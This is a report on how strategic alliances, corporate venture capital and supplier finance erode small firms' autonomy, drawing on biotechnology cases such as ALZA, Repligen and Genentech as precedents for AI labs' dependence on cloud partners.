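# Strategic alliances in biotechnology and other industries as precedents for AI lab independence

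## How small innovators come to depend on large partners

Small companies with promising technology often rely on much larger firms for something they cannot supply themselves. For example, a biotechnology company may have a good drug candidate but no money for large clinical trials, or a young telephone company may have customers waiting but no network to connect them. The larger firm provides the money, the scarce input or the route to customers, and in return it receives rights, such as shares, a licence to future products or a say in certain decisions. Each right that the smaller firm, or junior partner, grants may reduce its autonomy, meaning its power to decide its research, spending, other partners and ownership.

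Companies that develop the most capable AI models make the same bargain, because training those models takes more computing power than they own. The US Federal Trade Commission staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examined Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. All three investors sell computing power to the lab they fund and also build their own AI models. OpenAI's stated aim is for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work, to benefit all of humanity. Holding to an aim like that could mean delaying a product or turning away a customer, which is hard for a lab whose partner can overrule it or cut off its computing power. The partner can also come to depend on the lab. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft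 $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue.

### Three kinds of deal

In a strategic alliance, firms that remain separate sign a contract to share research, money or marketing over several years. The classic example pairs a biotechnology company with a pharmaceutical company. "Biotech-Pharma Alliances", a chapter in *The Business of Biotechnology*, likens these deals to buying a technology on a "pay-as-you-go installment plan". The pharmaceutical company pays a sum at signing, funds research, makes further "milestone" payments as the drug advances, and pays a royalty on any sales. In return, it gets rights to the product and control rights, which are contractual powers to make or veto particular decisions, such as whether to stop a project. Much of the negotiation and the final contract concerns these control rights.

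Corporate venture capital is minority investment in startups by an operating company, usually for strategic as well as financial reasons. Hallen, Katila and Rosenberger, in *How Do Social Defenses Work?* (2014), studied 700 young American technology firms that faced a choice about taking such money between 1979 and 2003. Some of the founders they interviewed wanted cash, while others wanted the use of a factory, a testing laboratory or a sales force. The corporation gets shares and an early look at technology that might upset its own business, which is often more important to it than the shares. But a corporation that understands the startup's product may copy it, or push the startup towards work that suits the corporation. One corporate investor told the researchers that its stakes let it "influence [ventures'] activities in directions that are of interest to us", well beyond what an ordinary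 research contract allowed.

Supplier finance is a loan or investment from a seller that the recipient spends largely on the seller's products. Suppose a supplier lends a customer $100 million, and the customer spends $80 million of it on equipment that cost the supplier $50 million to make. The supplier's net outlay is $70 million, but it is owed $100 million and can report $80 million in sales. The customer gets equipment it could not otherwise afford, but it cannot spend most of the money with a competing seller. FTC staff call the AI version "circular spending" and suggest that it may be one way cloud companies limit their potential losses.

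A single agreement can combine these forms. In April 2026, Amazon announced that it would invest another $5 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion to follow, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, according to 陆's report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (2026).

### Influence without a majority

A shareholder with more than half of a company's votes can decide most shareholder resolutions. Few business decisions reach a shareholder vote, though, and some of those that do need more than a simple majority. In the UK, a holder of more than 25% of the votes can generally block a "special resolution", which a company may need to raise money for a new venture or sell important assets. Competition authorities have therefore long examined stakes below 50%. The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority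 treats a minority stake as a possible change of control if it comes with vetoes over strategic decisions.

Guidance from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's merger regulator, distinguishes three levels of control or influence over a company. The highest is a controlling interest, generally more than 50% of the votes. Next is de facto control, the ability to determine a company's policy without a majority. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect policy on matters such as the budget, the business plan or the choice of senior managers. Material influence can come from sources other than a shareholding. For example, a lender may be able to threaten to withdraw its loans, or a supplier to withhold an input that the company cannot easily buy elsewhere. The ordinary protections of a minority investor, such as rights to information or to sell its stake, are unlikely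 to amount to material influence, and economic dependence counts only if it gives the stronger firm a real ability to affect strategic decisions.

An invented example illustrates the main ways small innovators come to depend on large partners. Alder is a small company developing a new battery. Brandt, a carmaker, owns 15% of Alder and pays for part of its research.

A veto right lets the partner block decisions but not impose its own. For example, Alder cannot build a second laboratory if Brandt refuses the consent their contract requires. A board seat gives the partner a vote on budgets and the choice of chief executive, and a chance to persuade the other directors. Brandt's one director, on a board of five, could convince two others to replace a chief executive who wants to sell to rival carmakers. The CMA considers a single seat unlikely to give material influence by itself. But an investor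 without a seat is not necessarily harmless. Few corporate venture investors sit on startups' boards, and Hallen and colleagues point out that by staying off they avoid a director's legal duty to act in the startup's interest.

The junior partner can also become dependent through terms that govern its products and customers. An opt-in right is an option to license a future product on terms fixed in advance, so the junior partner does the early work and the larger firm licenses only the products it wants. Brandt pays the agreed $20 million for Alder's best design when another carmaker would have paid $60 million. A right of first negotiation is weaker, since it only obliges the junior partner to bargain with one firm before offering a product to anyone else. The delay can still lose a sale, as when Alder spends ninety days in fruitless talks with Brandt about a truck battery and the truck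 maker that wanted it signs with a competitor. Exclusivity confines the junior partner to one buyer, supplier or distributor. If Alder may sell car batteries only to Brandt, it has no other buyer for them when Brandt's cars sell badly.

A large partner can also gain influence over a small one in two ways that may need no special contract clause. The first is by controlling the next payment to a company that is short of cash. Suppose Alder has four months' money left, and Brandt lets it know that the next instalment would come sooner if Alder dropped its work on home batteries. The second is through access to information. Brandt's engineers could read Alder's monthly test results, learn which chemistries fail, and start a competing project with one that works. FTC staff raised the same possibility about cloud companies, which see technical and financial details of the AI labs they fund and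 could use that information in rival products.

### Incomplete contracts and hold-up

Research is unpredictable, so even a carefully drafted contract cannot list everything that might happen over ten years. Economists call such a contract incomplete, and the important question is who decides when something unforeseen comes up. In his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Oliver Hart (2017) calls the power to decide what the contract leaves out a residual control right, and argues that owning an asset means holding this right over it.

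Hart's example is a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, high-ash coal turns out to be cheaper for the mine to dig but more expensive for the plant to burn. The contract did not specify ash content, so the mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. The plant has little choice, because bringing coal from another mine would cost too much. Using a partner's dependence to extract better terms after it has committed itself is called hold-up. The plant's owners can foresee the problem even though they cannot write a contract that prevents it. They may instead build at an equal distance from several mines and accept higher transport costs in order to have a choice of supplier.

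The plant's owner could also buy the mine. The owner would then decide which coal to dig, and could safely build next door. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would need permission to try a better way of running the mine, and the owner could use that veto to claim part of the gain. The manager would then have less reason to come up with ideas. This is the economic case for leaving an innovator independent, and it is especially strong when the larger firm is paying mostly for ideas. Hart adds that buying the mine achieves little if nobody can replace the manager, who can still hold out for more. Similarly, a drug company may gain little from buying a laboratory if the scientists leave.

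Hart then replaces the power plant with an investor whose money the mine needs. The investor worries that the manager will take a large salary or pursue a pet strategy, and may therefore ask for control rights before paying anything, so not every such right is an attempt at domination. Often the parties make control depend on results. Hart cites a study of venture capital contracts by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg, in which investors could gain voting or board control if a startup's earnings or net worth fell below a set level.

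Financial weakness can hurt a junior partner's bargaining position even before it signs an alliance. *Supplemental Materials for "The Control of Technology Alliances"* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) reports that in early 1991, managers at ImmuLogic, an allergy-drug company, feared that a pharmaceutical company would drag out negotiations until ImmuLogic was nearly out of money and then demand concessions. ImmuLogic sold shares to the public that May and signed an alliance in December, keeping an equal role in planning American marketing. This is only one case, but it fits the pattern that *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (Merges and Lerner, 1997) found in 200 contracts, where smaller firms in better financial health kept more control rights.

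Junior partners also negotiate terms meant to keep a large shareholder in check:

- A standstill is a shareholder's promise not to buy above a set stake, or seek control, for a set time.
- A voting agreement tells a shareholder how to vote its shares, for instance in line with the board's recommendation.
- Non-voting shares give their holder a claim on profits and no vote.
- Independent directors, who have no ties to the partner, can review dealings between the two firms and refuse those that favour the partner.

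All four protections apply to shares and board seats, and none prevents a partner from delaying a payment, exercising an option or enforcing an exclusive contract. Regulators have also looked beyond shares and board seats. According to a submission to the CMA by the law firm Clifford Chance, Google's investment in Anthropic carried no votes and no board seat, but the CMA still examined whether other rights attached to it might give Google substantial influence.

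### Four decisions

Autonomy is therefore easier to judge one kind of decision at a time. Autonomy in research depends on who can start, redirect or stop a project. In spending, it depends on who sets the budget and whether the company can move money when its plans change. Decisions about partners cover suppliers and customers as well as collaborators. Decisions about ownership cover who may buy the company and who appoints the people who run it.

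A firm can be secure on one of these and weak on another. Suppose Brandt has signed a ten-year standstill and can never hold more than 20% of Alder, but a joint committee chooses Alder's projects and Brandt has the casting vote. Alder is safe from takeover but cannot choose its own research. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), the CMA's decision on whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI, describes a position closer to the reverse. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue, while Microsoft's influence over computing power and commercial rights constrained OpenAI's dealings with other companies.

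A company can lose control over its spending even if its partner has no veto, because promising years of purchases commits part of its future budget. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, warns that Anthropic's cloud commitments could put heavy pressure on its margins if customer demand slows.

Biotechnology contracts give some statistical support for treating decisions about control rights separately. Lerner and Merges tracked 25 control rights and checked how often each pair appeared together. Only 10 of the 300 possible pairs overlapped so much that each right appeared in at least two-thirds of the contracts containing the other. A partner's hold on one right is therefore a fairly weak predictor of whether it holds another.

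### What famous cases can show

The best-documented partnerships are not a random sample, since some left detailed records because the junior partner grew into a large public company, and others because the partners ended up in court. The successes may make dependence look safer than it usually is, and the lawsuits may make it look more dangerous. Many alliances just end. Eli Lilly extended a project with the biotechnology firm Repligen in June 1995 and cancelled its involvement three months later, citing a change in internal priorities. A handful of cases can show how a clause worked and what happened afterwards, but not how often it leads to the same result. FTC staff give a similar warning about their own study, which covered only three partnerships.

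Contracts are limited evidence too, because a contractual right shows that a partner could exert influence but not whether it did. That potential is enough for the CMA to find material influence, but a historian of a partnership also needs to know whether and how the partner used the right. Microsoft had a right to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit board under the agreements of 2019 and 2021, and never used it. An unused right can still matter if managers drop a plan because they expect a fight over it, though outsiders will rarely find a record of that. Using a right does not guarantee obedience either. When the drug-delivery company ALZA gave the Swiss firm Ciba-Geigy almost total formal control in 1978, some of ALZA's researchers ignored Ciba-Geigy's instructions outright.

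## ALZA, Ciba-Geigy and the study of 200 biotechnology contracts

In January 1978, ALZA had little more than $1 million in the bank and was spending $2 million a month more than it earned. The company, which started in California in 1968, developed new ways of delivering drugs into the body. According to Lerner and Merges (1998), in *The Control of Technology Alliances*, it had almost used up its bank credit and had broken several conditions of its loans. It also could not sell shares to the public, because the stock market was weak and investors thought its earlier statements had been too optimistic. That January, it signed an alliance with the Swiss pharmaceutical giant Ciba-Geigy and gave it almost total control.

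The terms covered all four kinds of decision. Ciba-Geigy had a super-majority on the joint board that reviewed and approved research projects. *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements* (Lerner and Malmendier, 2005) reports that Ciba-Geigy could guide 90% of ALZA's research through panels that its representatives dominated. It could block any other alliance by ALZA, and it could license and manufacture any product that ALZA had developed or would develop later. It held eight of the eleven seats on ALZA's board of directors, enough to settle a budget. It also received a new class of shares that it could convert into 53% of ALZA's equity. Until it converted them, the shares carried 80% of the votes, which let Ciba-Geigy use ALZA's losses for tax purposes.

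Ciba-Geigy found these rights hard to use. ALZA's managers kept looking for other partners. The panels eventually approved most of their requests, but took so long that some of ALZA's scientists began asking senior Ciba-Geigy officials directly. Others ignored Ciba-Geigy's middle managers altogether. Ciba-Geigy also had great difficulty enforcing the contract's requirement for detailed reports on ALZA's work. Its officials believed that ALZA's scientists were publishing results they should have kept for the alliance. They grew reluctant to share Ciba-Geigy's technology because they worried it would leak through those articles or through ALZA's work with other drug companies. In November 1981, Ciba-Geigy agreed to end the alliance and sell its shares back to ALZA.

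Ciba-Geigy could win any vote, but it depended on scientists for the research and could not easily watch or direct their daily work. Even so, the scientists' resistance did not reliably protect ALZA. The company still had to wait for permission to work with others, and it regained its independence only because Ciba-Geigy was willing to sell.

### Two labs with money in the bank

ImmuLogic, the allergy-drug company, sold shares to the public in May 1991, before negotiating an alliance. This gave it an alternative that ALZA lacked, so it could have refused a bad offer when it signed with the pharmaceutical company Marion Merrell Dow that December. The trade magazine *In Vivo* called the alliance "a partnership in fact as well as name".

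Repligen was also in good financial health when it signed with Eli Lilly in May 1992. It had ended its previous financial year with about $33 million in cash, well above the average for biotechnology companies making such deals, although analysts worried about what would happen if an earlier alliance with Merck ended. The new project, an antibody treatment for inflammation after heart attacks, was at a very early stage. Lerner and Merges report that the companies negotiated at length over three rights: running the clinical trials, deciding the marketing strategy, and developing and running the manufacturing process.

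The two companies divided these rights largely by expertise. Repligen had a great deal of control over developing the main drug candidate, which it knew best, while Lilly could closely review work on side products. Lilly, which had long experience selling drugs, made all the marketing decisions. Repligen kept the manufacturing rights unless it ran into severe trouble with regulators.

Repligen accepted a lower royalty in exchange for the right to manufacture the drug. For every $100 of sales, it would receive a $5 royalty and charge Lilly about $15 for making the drug, which was more than it expected to spend. If it could make the drug for $10, for example, it would keep another $5. It had to lower its price only if its costs fell below $8. Control rights and money are therefore partly interchangeable, so a contract that gives a company generous control rights may give it less money, and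 vice versa.

Repligen's shares rose 9% relative to the market in the three days around the announcement of its deal with Lilly, compared with about 2% for a typical research announcement by a high-technology company. The drug reached its first human trials in thirteen months. But none of Repligen's rights could keep Lilly interested, and Lilly dropped out in 1995.

### Why a lab without cash gives up too much

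A company that urgently needs money accepts poor terms. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in *The Management of Innovation* (1994) that a lab's lack of money can also lead both sides to choose an arrangement that makes the project itself less valuable. *Financial Contracting in Biotech Strategic Alliances* (Robinson and Stuart, 2002) summarises their model. A researcher with no money tries to invent something for a customer, who also contributes to the project, for instance by funding it. No court can verify how hard the researcher worked, and the two sides bargain over a price only once there is something to sell, but they can agree at the start who will own the result.

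As with the mine manager in Hart's example, ownership affects how hard people work. If the lab owns the invention, the funder has to buy the right to use it, so the scientists can expect a good share of its value. A funder that already owns the invention owes them nothing more.

Suppose a project is worth $100 million if the lab owns it, and the lab and the funder get $50 million each. If the funder owns the project, the scientists work less hard and it is worth only $80 million, but the funder keeps all of it. The funder will therefore agree to lab ownership only if the lab pays it at least $30 million in advance. The lab would be willing to pay that, since it would still come out $20 million ahead. But if the lab doesn't have the cash, the funder takes ownership and the project is worth $20 million less.

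The lab could offer to pay later, out of its half. But if its scientists expect to hand over $30 million of their $50 million, their reward is again small and they will try less hard. The lab does better if it can raise the money from someone else before it negotiates, as ImmuLogic did.

The lab's lack of cash does not always cause this loss. If the project were worth only $45 million under the funder's control, the funder would let the lab keep control without asking for payment, because half of the $100 million it would be worth under the lab's control is more. Some tasks also depend more on the funder's effort than on the lab's. Aghion and Tirole's general principle, taken from earlier work by Hart and others, is that control should go to the side that can do most to raise the project's value. By that standard, Repligen lost little by leaving the marketing to Lilly.

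### What the 200 contracts showed

If Aghion and Tirole are right, labs with more money should keep more control. Lerner and Merges tested this on their 200 contracts, which biotechnology companies signed with pharmaceutical companies or each other between 1980 and 1995. For each contract, they counted how many of the 25 control rights went to the company paying for the research. They left out rights that appeared in more than 95% of contracts or fewer than 5%, since these varied too little to be informative.

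Many of the 25 rights concern research and products, such as the right to run clinical trials, end particular projects, shelve a product, or delay the publication of results. Others cover manufacturing, marketing, patents and sub-licences. Others concern ownership and governance, including a seat on the lab's board, control of the alliance's top committee, and the right to buy shares. None directly sets the lab's overall budget, so counting them is a poor guide to the lab's autonomy in spending.

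Funders that owned part of a lab did not usually have formal control of the joint work. When the funder held shares in the lab, it also had a seat on the board in 38% of cases and controlled the alliance's top committee in only 7%. Even among funders with a board seat, only 12% controlled that committee. ALZA's contract was extreme in giving the funder shares, a board seat and control of the committee.

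Richer labs kept more rights. Lerner and Merges used regression, which estimates the link between two things while holding others constant. In one version, an extra $100 million of shareholders' equity (a company's assets minus its debts, here in 1995 dollars) was associated with about 1.1 fewer rights for the funder, starting from nearly ten for a lab with no equity. The link held when they compared only contracts signed in the same year, when they dropped rights that often appeared together, and when they accounted for earlier dealings between the two companies.

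Wealth clearly helped, but its effect was small for companies of the size in the study. Repligen's total assets of $41 million were well above average, and by the same method a difference of that size corresponds to about a third of one right. The lab's wealth, its patents and the state of the stock market together explained only about 5% of the variation between contracts, so wealth was a weak guide to the terms a lab would get.

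The results for the stage of the project fit the theory less well. Aghion and Tirole's argument suggests that the lab should keep more control over early research, because contracts for it are especially incomplete and success depends heavily on the scientists' effort. Lerner and Merges found the opposite in a simple comparison, with labs giving up more rights the earlier they signed. They caution that this comparison may reflect other factors, and the pattern was unclear in their regressions. In their published summary, they call this evidence "more ambiguous" than the result on money.

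Bargaining power may explain some of it. In *A Multi-Dimensional View of Alliance Complexity and Value Division*, Hansen and Higgins (2008) argue that a funder with its own factories and sales force wants to settle manufacturing and marketing rights as early as possible. The lab would rather wait, because its research becomes more valuable as the uncertainty falls. They cite Higgins's *The allocation of control rights in pharmaceutical alliances* (2007) as evidence that the timing of a contract affects the companies' bargaining positions and the activities it covers. On this view, an early-stage lab gives up control because it has little to show yet, even though its own judgement matters most at that stage.

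The patent results also fit the theory poorly. Among labs with little money, those with more patents related to the project gave the funder more control rights, but among richer labs, those with more patents gave fewer. Lerner and Merges see this as a reason to doubt that companies design alliances to maximise their joint value. One possible explanation is that good patents make funders want more control over a lab, and only labs with money can refuse to give it.

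A weakness of counting rights is that it gives the power to run clinical trials the same weight as the power to register shares for sale. *Can’t Buy Me Rights! The Contractual Structure of Asymmetrical Inter-firm Collaborations*, a survey of deals between biotechnology and pharmaceutical companies, identified 15 control rights but found that the parties mainly fought over five: patent ownership, production, further development of the technology, management of the collaboration, and the right to market everywhere. Bargaining position and the need to motivate each side both affected who received these rights.

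More rights are not always better for the lab, either. Haeussler and Higgins (2012) surveyed biotechnology companies for *Explaining Preferences for Control Rights in Strategic Alliances* and found that the companies wanted rights that matched their strengths. A right can also bring a duty to make decisions well, and a small lab may be happy to let its partner run an expensive patent lawsuit. But companies that planned to start selling their own drugs wanted marketing rights before they had any sales force. Giving up a right that seems useless today can therefore make it harder for a lab to change its business later.

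### Lack of money or poor management?

Labs may run out of money because they are badly managed, and a funder would want control of a badly managed lab however much cash it had. If so, the link between running out of money and losing control could have little to do with a lab's inability to pay. ALZA fits this explanation quite well. Lerner and Merges note that its leaders had shown little ability to direct its research during the 1970s, and that Ciba-Geigy may have seen little benefit in leaving them in charge.

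It fits ImmuLogic less well. The company feared a pharmaceutical partner's demands in March 1991 but got good terms in December. The main change in between was that it had sold shares. This is only suggestive, because nobody knows what terms it would have got in March.

Changes in the stock market provide a better test, because a good quarter for biotechnology shares does not make any particular lab's managers better. Lerner and Merges found that when biotechnology companies as a group had raised more money from the public in the previous quarter, funders received fewer of the five rights over clinical trials, manufacturing and marketing. This supports the idea that access to money matters in itself. But they found no clear link between the market and the full count of 25 rights, so the evidence covers only the rights most involved in running an alliance.

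Lerner and Tsai (2000), in *Do Equity Financing Cycles Matter?*, tracked the outcomes of 200 agreements from the same period. Aghion and Tirole's model implies that some labs give up control in bad markets even though the project would be worth more if they kept it, so those projects should do worse. As predicted, agreements that a lab signed when little outside equity was available, and that gave the partner most of the control, were significantly less successful than the others.

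By December 1998, only 14% of the alliances had led to an approved product, including 5% of those that began at the discovery stage. Some of the alliances were only about three years old by then, which is very little time to develop a drug.

Poor management could still explain part of this result. A strong lab can often wait for the market to recover, so the labs that signed away control in a bad year may have already been weaker. But *Do equity financing cycles matter?* (Lerner, Shane and Tsai, 2003), the published version of the study, found that small biotechnology companies appeared more likely to rely on a large partner in bad markets than to pay for research with money they had raised themselves. The labs that signed in bad years may therefore have included competent companies that would normally have paid for their own research.

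Poor management may well have contributed to ALZA's position in 1978, but it does not easily explain what happened to the contracts later. When the stock market improved, companies were disproportionately likely to renegotiate deals signed in a bad market that had given the partner most of the control. Rising share prices let companies raise cash, but they do not make managers more competent. In the earlier example, the lab would now have the $30 million it needed to buy back ownership. The funder has to agree to any change, so renegotiation also suggests that the new terms left it no worse off.

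### The right to end a project

Ciba-Geigy tried to control ALZA's research by supervising it. A funder can also control research by threatening to end the project and keep what the lab has discovered. Lerner and Malmendier analysed this threat in 580 biotechnology research agreements in the published version of their study (2010).

Funders worry that a lab will spend money meant for one project on another. In the three years before signing, the typical lab in the study had made four other research agreements, three of them involving similar technology. A lab's scientists may also want to run more experiments for an academic article when the funder would prefer to continue developing a drug. In 1993, the biotechnology company Alkermes sued its smaller partner Cortex Pharmaceuticals, claiming that Cortex's work on a drug for a brain condition violated Alkermes's exclusive rights.

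If the two companies already have a particular drug in mind, the contract can list the experiments the lab must carry out. If they don't, the funder may see that the lab has drifted from the project but be unable to prove it in court. Lerner and Malmendier's solution is to let the funder end the agreement for any reason and take broad rights to the research if it does.

Here is an example with invented numbers. If the lab concentrates on the agreed project, the drug is worth 100 to the funder and the lab's side discoveries are worth 10 to the lab. If the lab follows its own interests, the drug is worth only 40, but the side discoveries are worth 30. The funder pays the lab 5 if it continues the agreement. If it ends the agreement, it pays nothing and takes all the rights, but it loses a quarter of the drug's value because it must find another lab. It also can't use the side discoveries as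 well, so they are worth only 30% as much to the funder as they were to the lab.

| What the lab did | Funder continues | Funder ends the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated on the agreed project | Funder 95, lab 15 | Funder 78, lab 0 |
| Followed its own interests | Funder 35, lab 35 | Funder 39, lab 0 |

The funder does better by continuing the agreement if the lab has concentrated on the project, and by ending it if the lab has not. The lab knows this, so it concentrates and receives 15, and nobody has to prove anything in court.

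The lab is safe from an unfair termination only because it is costly to replace. If the funder could find another lab and lose just 3% of the drug's value, it would get 100 by ending the agreement with a lab that had done everything right, and 95 by continuing. The contract could prevent this by moving the payment, so that the funder pays 5 for ending the agreement and nothing for continuing. A termination fee is therefore especially valuable to a junior partner whose work others could take over.

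Lerner and Malmendier report that 39% of the agreements gave the funder an unconditional right to terminate, and that 11% combined it with broad rights to the research. The combination appeared in 15% of agreements with no specified lead drug and in 9% of the others. After they allowed for other differences between the contracts, the odds of finding the combination were almost twice as high when no drug was specified. The termination right by itself was not related to the lack of a specified drug, which suggests that the transfer of the research is an important part of the bargain.

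The lab's finances mattered here too, though less clearly. The model predicts that a poor lab will accept this arrangement only when the research is hard to specify, and makes no such prediction for a rich one. The link between unspecified research and the termination clause was strong among labs with below-average profits. It was about half as large among the other labs and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two groups could also have been due to chance.

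Lerner and Malmendier also tested whether funders used these clauses to protect themselves against incompetent researchers. They used the reputation of the investment bank that took a lab public as a rough measure of the lab's quality. If funders were mainly worried about incompetence, the pattern should have been stronger among labs with less prestigious banks. It was stronger among labs with more prestigious banks, although again the difference was not statistically significant. They could not measure bargaining power directly and do not rule it out as an explanation. Their sample also leans towards successful companies, because it comes largely from contracts that listed companies had to disclose, and the clauses may be more common among small private labs.

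A lab under this kind of contract has more day-to-day freedom than ALZA had, because it does not need a panel's approval for each experiment. But it has to stay close to what the funder wants, and it would lose a great deal if the funder left, including side discoveries that it could have offered to another partner or developed alone.

### Trust and shareholdings

Hansen and Higgins found that companies that had worked together before signed less complex agreements, but that their history had no effect on how they divided the control rights. This suggests that a good working relationship is unlikely to win a junior partner more control in the next contract.

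Contracts also contain promises that depend almost entirely on goodwill. Robinson and Stuart examined 126 agreements for early genetic research from before 1998. Many required the lab to spend set hours on particular tasks, and many required the pharmaceutical company to develop the alliance's drugs as vigorously as its own. People in the industry told them that there was no explicit way of monitoring either promise. The second matters to a lab that has given up marketing rights, because its partner can let a product fail by neglecting it. A joint committee may help by giving the lab somewhere to object, though much then depends on who decides if the committee cannot agree. Hanisch, Reuer, Haeussler and colleagues (2024) study how partners delegate authority in an alliance and how it reverts in *Hybrid Administrative Interfaces*.

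Aghion and Tirole's model does not explain shareholdings well. In the model, it does not matter whether the funder receives shares, because the parties can always adjust the licence fee instead. Yet the funder bought shares in 81 of the 126 agreements that Robinson and Stuart studied. The stakes were small, averaging roughly 5% of the lab's value, and many contracts strictly limited the funder's freedom to buy more shares on the open market. Robinson and Stuart infer that shares bring some control even without a board seat or special voting rights. Labs would have little reason to negotiate such limits if a shareholding were only another way of paying for research.

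## Genentech under Roche's majority ownership, 1990–2009

In 1990, the biotechnology company Genentech sold 60% of itself to Roche, a Swiss pharmaceutical company. Roche mostly left Genentech's scientists alone for the next eighteen years, whereas Ciba-Geigy had tried to direct ALZA's research through panels and a board majority. Roche bought the rest of Genentech in 2009, after eight months of resistance from Genentech's independent directors. Contracts restrained Roche quite tightly until 1999 and loosely afterwards, so comparing the two periods gives some idea of whether Genentech owed its freedom to its contracts or to Roche's interests.

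### The sale of 1990

Genentech led the young biotechnology industry, but its heart-attack drug Activase had sold more slowly than investors hoped. Its share price had fallen from more than $60 in 1987 to about $20. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Swiss Drug Firm Buys Majority of Genentech Stock*, Roche agreed to invest $2.1 billion, but only $492 million went to Genentech, in exchange for new shares. Roche spent the rest on half the existing shares, at $36 each, 65% above the market price. It also got an option to buy the remaining shares over the next five years.

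Robert Swanson, Genentech's founder, said the company could now pursue its research without worrying about Wall Street's demands for high quarterly profits. Fritz Gerber, Roche's chairman, said of Genentech's entrepreneurial culture, "We'd be the last ones to kill that spirit."

A governance agreement took away many of the powers that a majority owner would normally have. These were its main limits, according to Genentech's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (1995), a document it sent to shareholders before a vote:

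- Roche had only two of the thirteen seats on Genentech's board. When shareholders elected the other directors, Roche generally had to split its votes in the same proportions as everyone else.
- Roche could not buy shares that would take it above 75% of the votes.
- Roche could not propose a merger unless a majority of the independent directors found that Genentech's business had suffered a lasting and substantial decline.
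- A merger needed the approval of most of the independent directors and of shareholders holding most of the shares that Roche did not own.

Roche could veto large acquisitions, large asset sales and most share issues, and it had a right of first negotiation over important licences. It could also avoid the limits on mergers by exercising its option and paying the agreed price.

### The 1995 extension and the marketing option

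Roche's option to take over Genentech was due to expire in June 1995, and Roche had not decided whether to use it. Genentech's directors were more worried that Roche would let the option lapse than that it would take over. They thought investors would see a lapse as a sign that Roche lacked confidence in the company, and that the share price would fall sharply. Scientists who held stock options might then leave, and the company might have to cut research to raise its short-term earnings. Genentech's autonomy in research therefore depended partly on its share price, which Roche's option was helping to support.

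Roche and Genentech agreed to extend the option for four years. Roche could buy the remaining shares for $62.50 each at the end of 1995, and the price rose every quarter until it reached $82 in mid-1999. The settlement of a shareholder lawsuit later added 50 cents. If Roche did not buy, the other shareholders could sell their shares at $60 in July 1999, with Roche providing the money. This right to sell protected them against a fall in the price, but Roche's option limited their gains, because nobody would pay much more than $82.50 for a share that Roche could take for that amount. BioWorld reported that the shares fell 5%, to $47.87, when the news came out.

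The extension also kept the governance agreement in force but raised the limit on Roche's holding from 75% to 79.9%. If shareholders had rejected it, Roche would have gained the right to choose a majority of the directors, all but two of whom would have had to be independent of Roche. Roche preferred to wait, telling shareholders that Genentech would do better as a more independent company, in a "climate of entrepreneurial and intellectual creativity", and that publicly traded shares gave key scientists a reason to improve the company's performance.

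Genentech's chief executive, G. Kirk Raab, had asked Roche for personal financial help during the talks. The board set up a committee to review the deal again, hired a second investment bank, and replaced Raab with Arthur Levinson, a scientist. The committee found no evidence that Raab had failed to seek the best possible terms, but acknowledged that no investigation could necessarily settle the matter. The limits on Roche's votes and board seats did not address this kind of influence over Genentech's negotiator.

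Roche also gained an opt-in right to Genentech's products outside the United States. It immediately got exclusive rights to Pulmozyme, a cystic fibrosis drug, outside the US and to various other products in Canada. For nearly every other product that completed Phase II (mid-stage human) trials in the next ten years, Roche could choose to take an exclusive licence. If it did, it generally had to pay half of Genentech's development costs, including those already incurred, and a royalty of 12.5% to 20% on its sales. Genentech would make the product and sell it to Roche at cost plus 20%.

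Suppose Genentech spent $100 million taking a drug through Phase II. If the results were poor, Roche could decline the drug and pay nothing. If they were good, Roche could pay $50 million, plus half the cost of the larger Phase III trials. On $1 billion of sales outside the US, it would owe Genentech between $125 million and $200 million in royalties.

Genentech's directors expected that sharing costs with Roche would let the company take more projects into development and reduce its losses when a drug failed in Phase III. In exchange, Genentech transferred its operations in Canada, Europe and Japan to Roche and lost the chance to sell its most promising drugs there itself. It kept "sole responsibility and full autonomy" for developing and marketing its products in the US. When Roche declined a product, Genentech could continue with it alone or find another partner.

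According to BioCentury's *Genentech, Roche Holdings Inc. deal* (1996), Roche decided in April 1996 not to license an antibody for breast cancer. Genentech kept developing the antibody, which became the drug Herceptin, and Roche signed a separate licence for it in July 1998. Under the terms reported in Genentech's *Amendment No. 5 to Schedule 14D-9* (2009), Roche would pay half of the worldwide development costs, plus a royalty of 20% on the first $500 million of sales each year and 22.5% on sales above that. On $1 billion of annual sales, Roche would owe $212.5 million in royalties, compared with at most $150 million at the standard rates that the two companies set in 1999. Some of the difference may reflect how much more was known about the drug by 1998, but Genentech still charged its majority owner a high price for a drug that the owner had earlier turned down.

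### Roche buys everything and sells part of it again

In June 1999, Roche used its option to buy the remaining third of Genentech at $82.50 a share. A month later it sold 20 million shares to the public at $97. They closed at $127 on their first day, Mary Welch reported in the newsletter BioWorld. The shareholders Roche had bought out received none of this gain.

The June purchase cost about $3.8 billion according to Genentech's *Schedule 14D-9* (2009), the company's formal response to Roche's later takeover bid, or $4.2 billion according to Welch. By March 2000, Roche had sold about 42% of Genentech for $9.3 billion and still owned the other 58%.

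Roche was Genentech's only shareholder for about a month in mid-1999. The old governance agreement had ended in June. In July, Roche had Genentech adopt new bylaws and sign a new contract, Genentech and Roche's *Affiliation Agreement* (1999), so Roche had already chosen the governance rules when the new public shareholders bought their shares.

| Term of the 1999 agreement or bylaws | What it provided |
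|---|---|
| Board | At least three directors from Roche, at least three independent directors and one Genentech executive |
| Proportional seats | Roche could at any time claim a share of the seats equal to its share of the stock, rounded up while it owned more than half |
| Committees | Roche could name at least one member of every board committee |
| Vetoes | Roche's directors had to approve buying or selling a business worth 10% or more of Genentech's assets, income or revenue, most share issues above 5% in two years, and most share buybacks |
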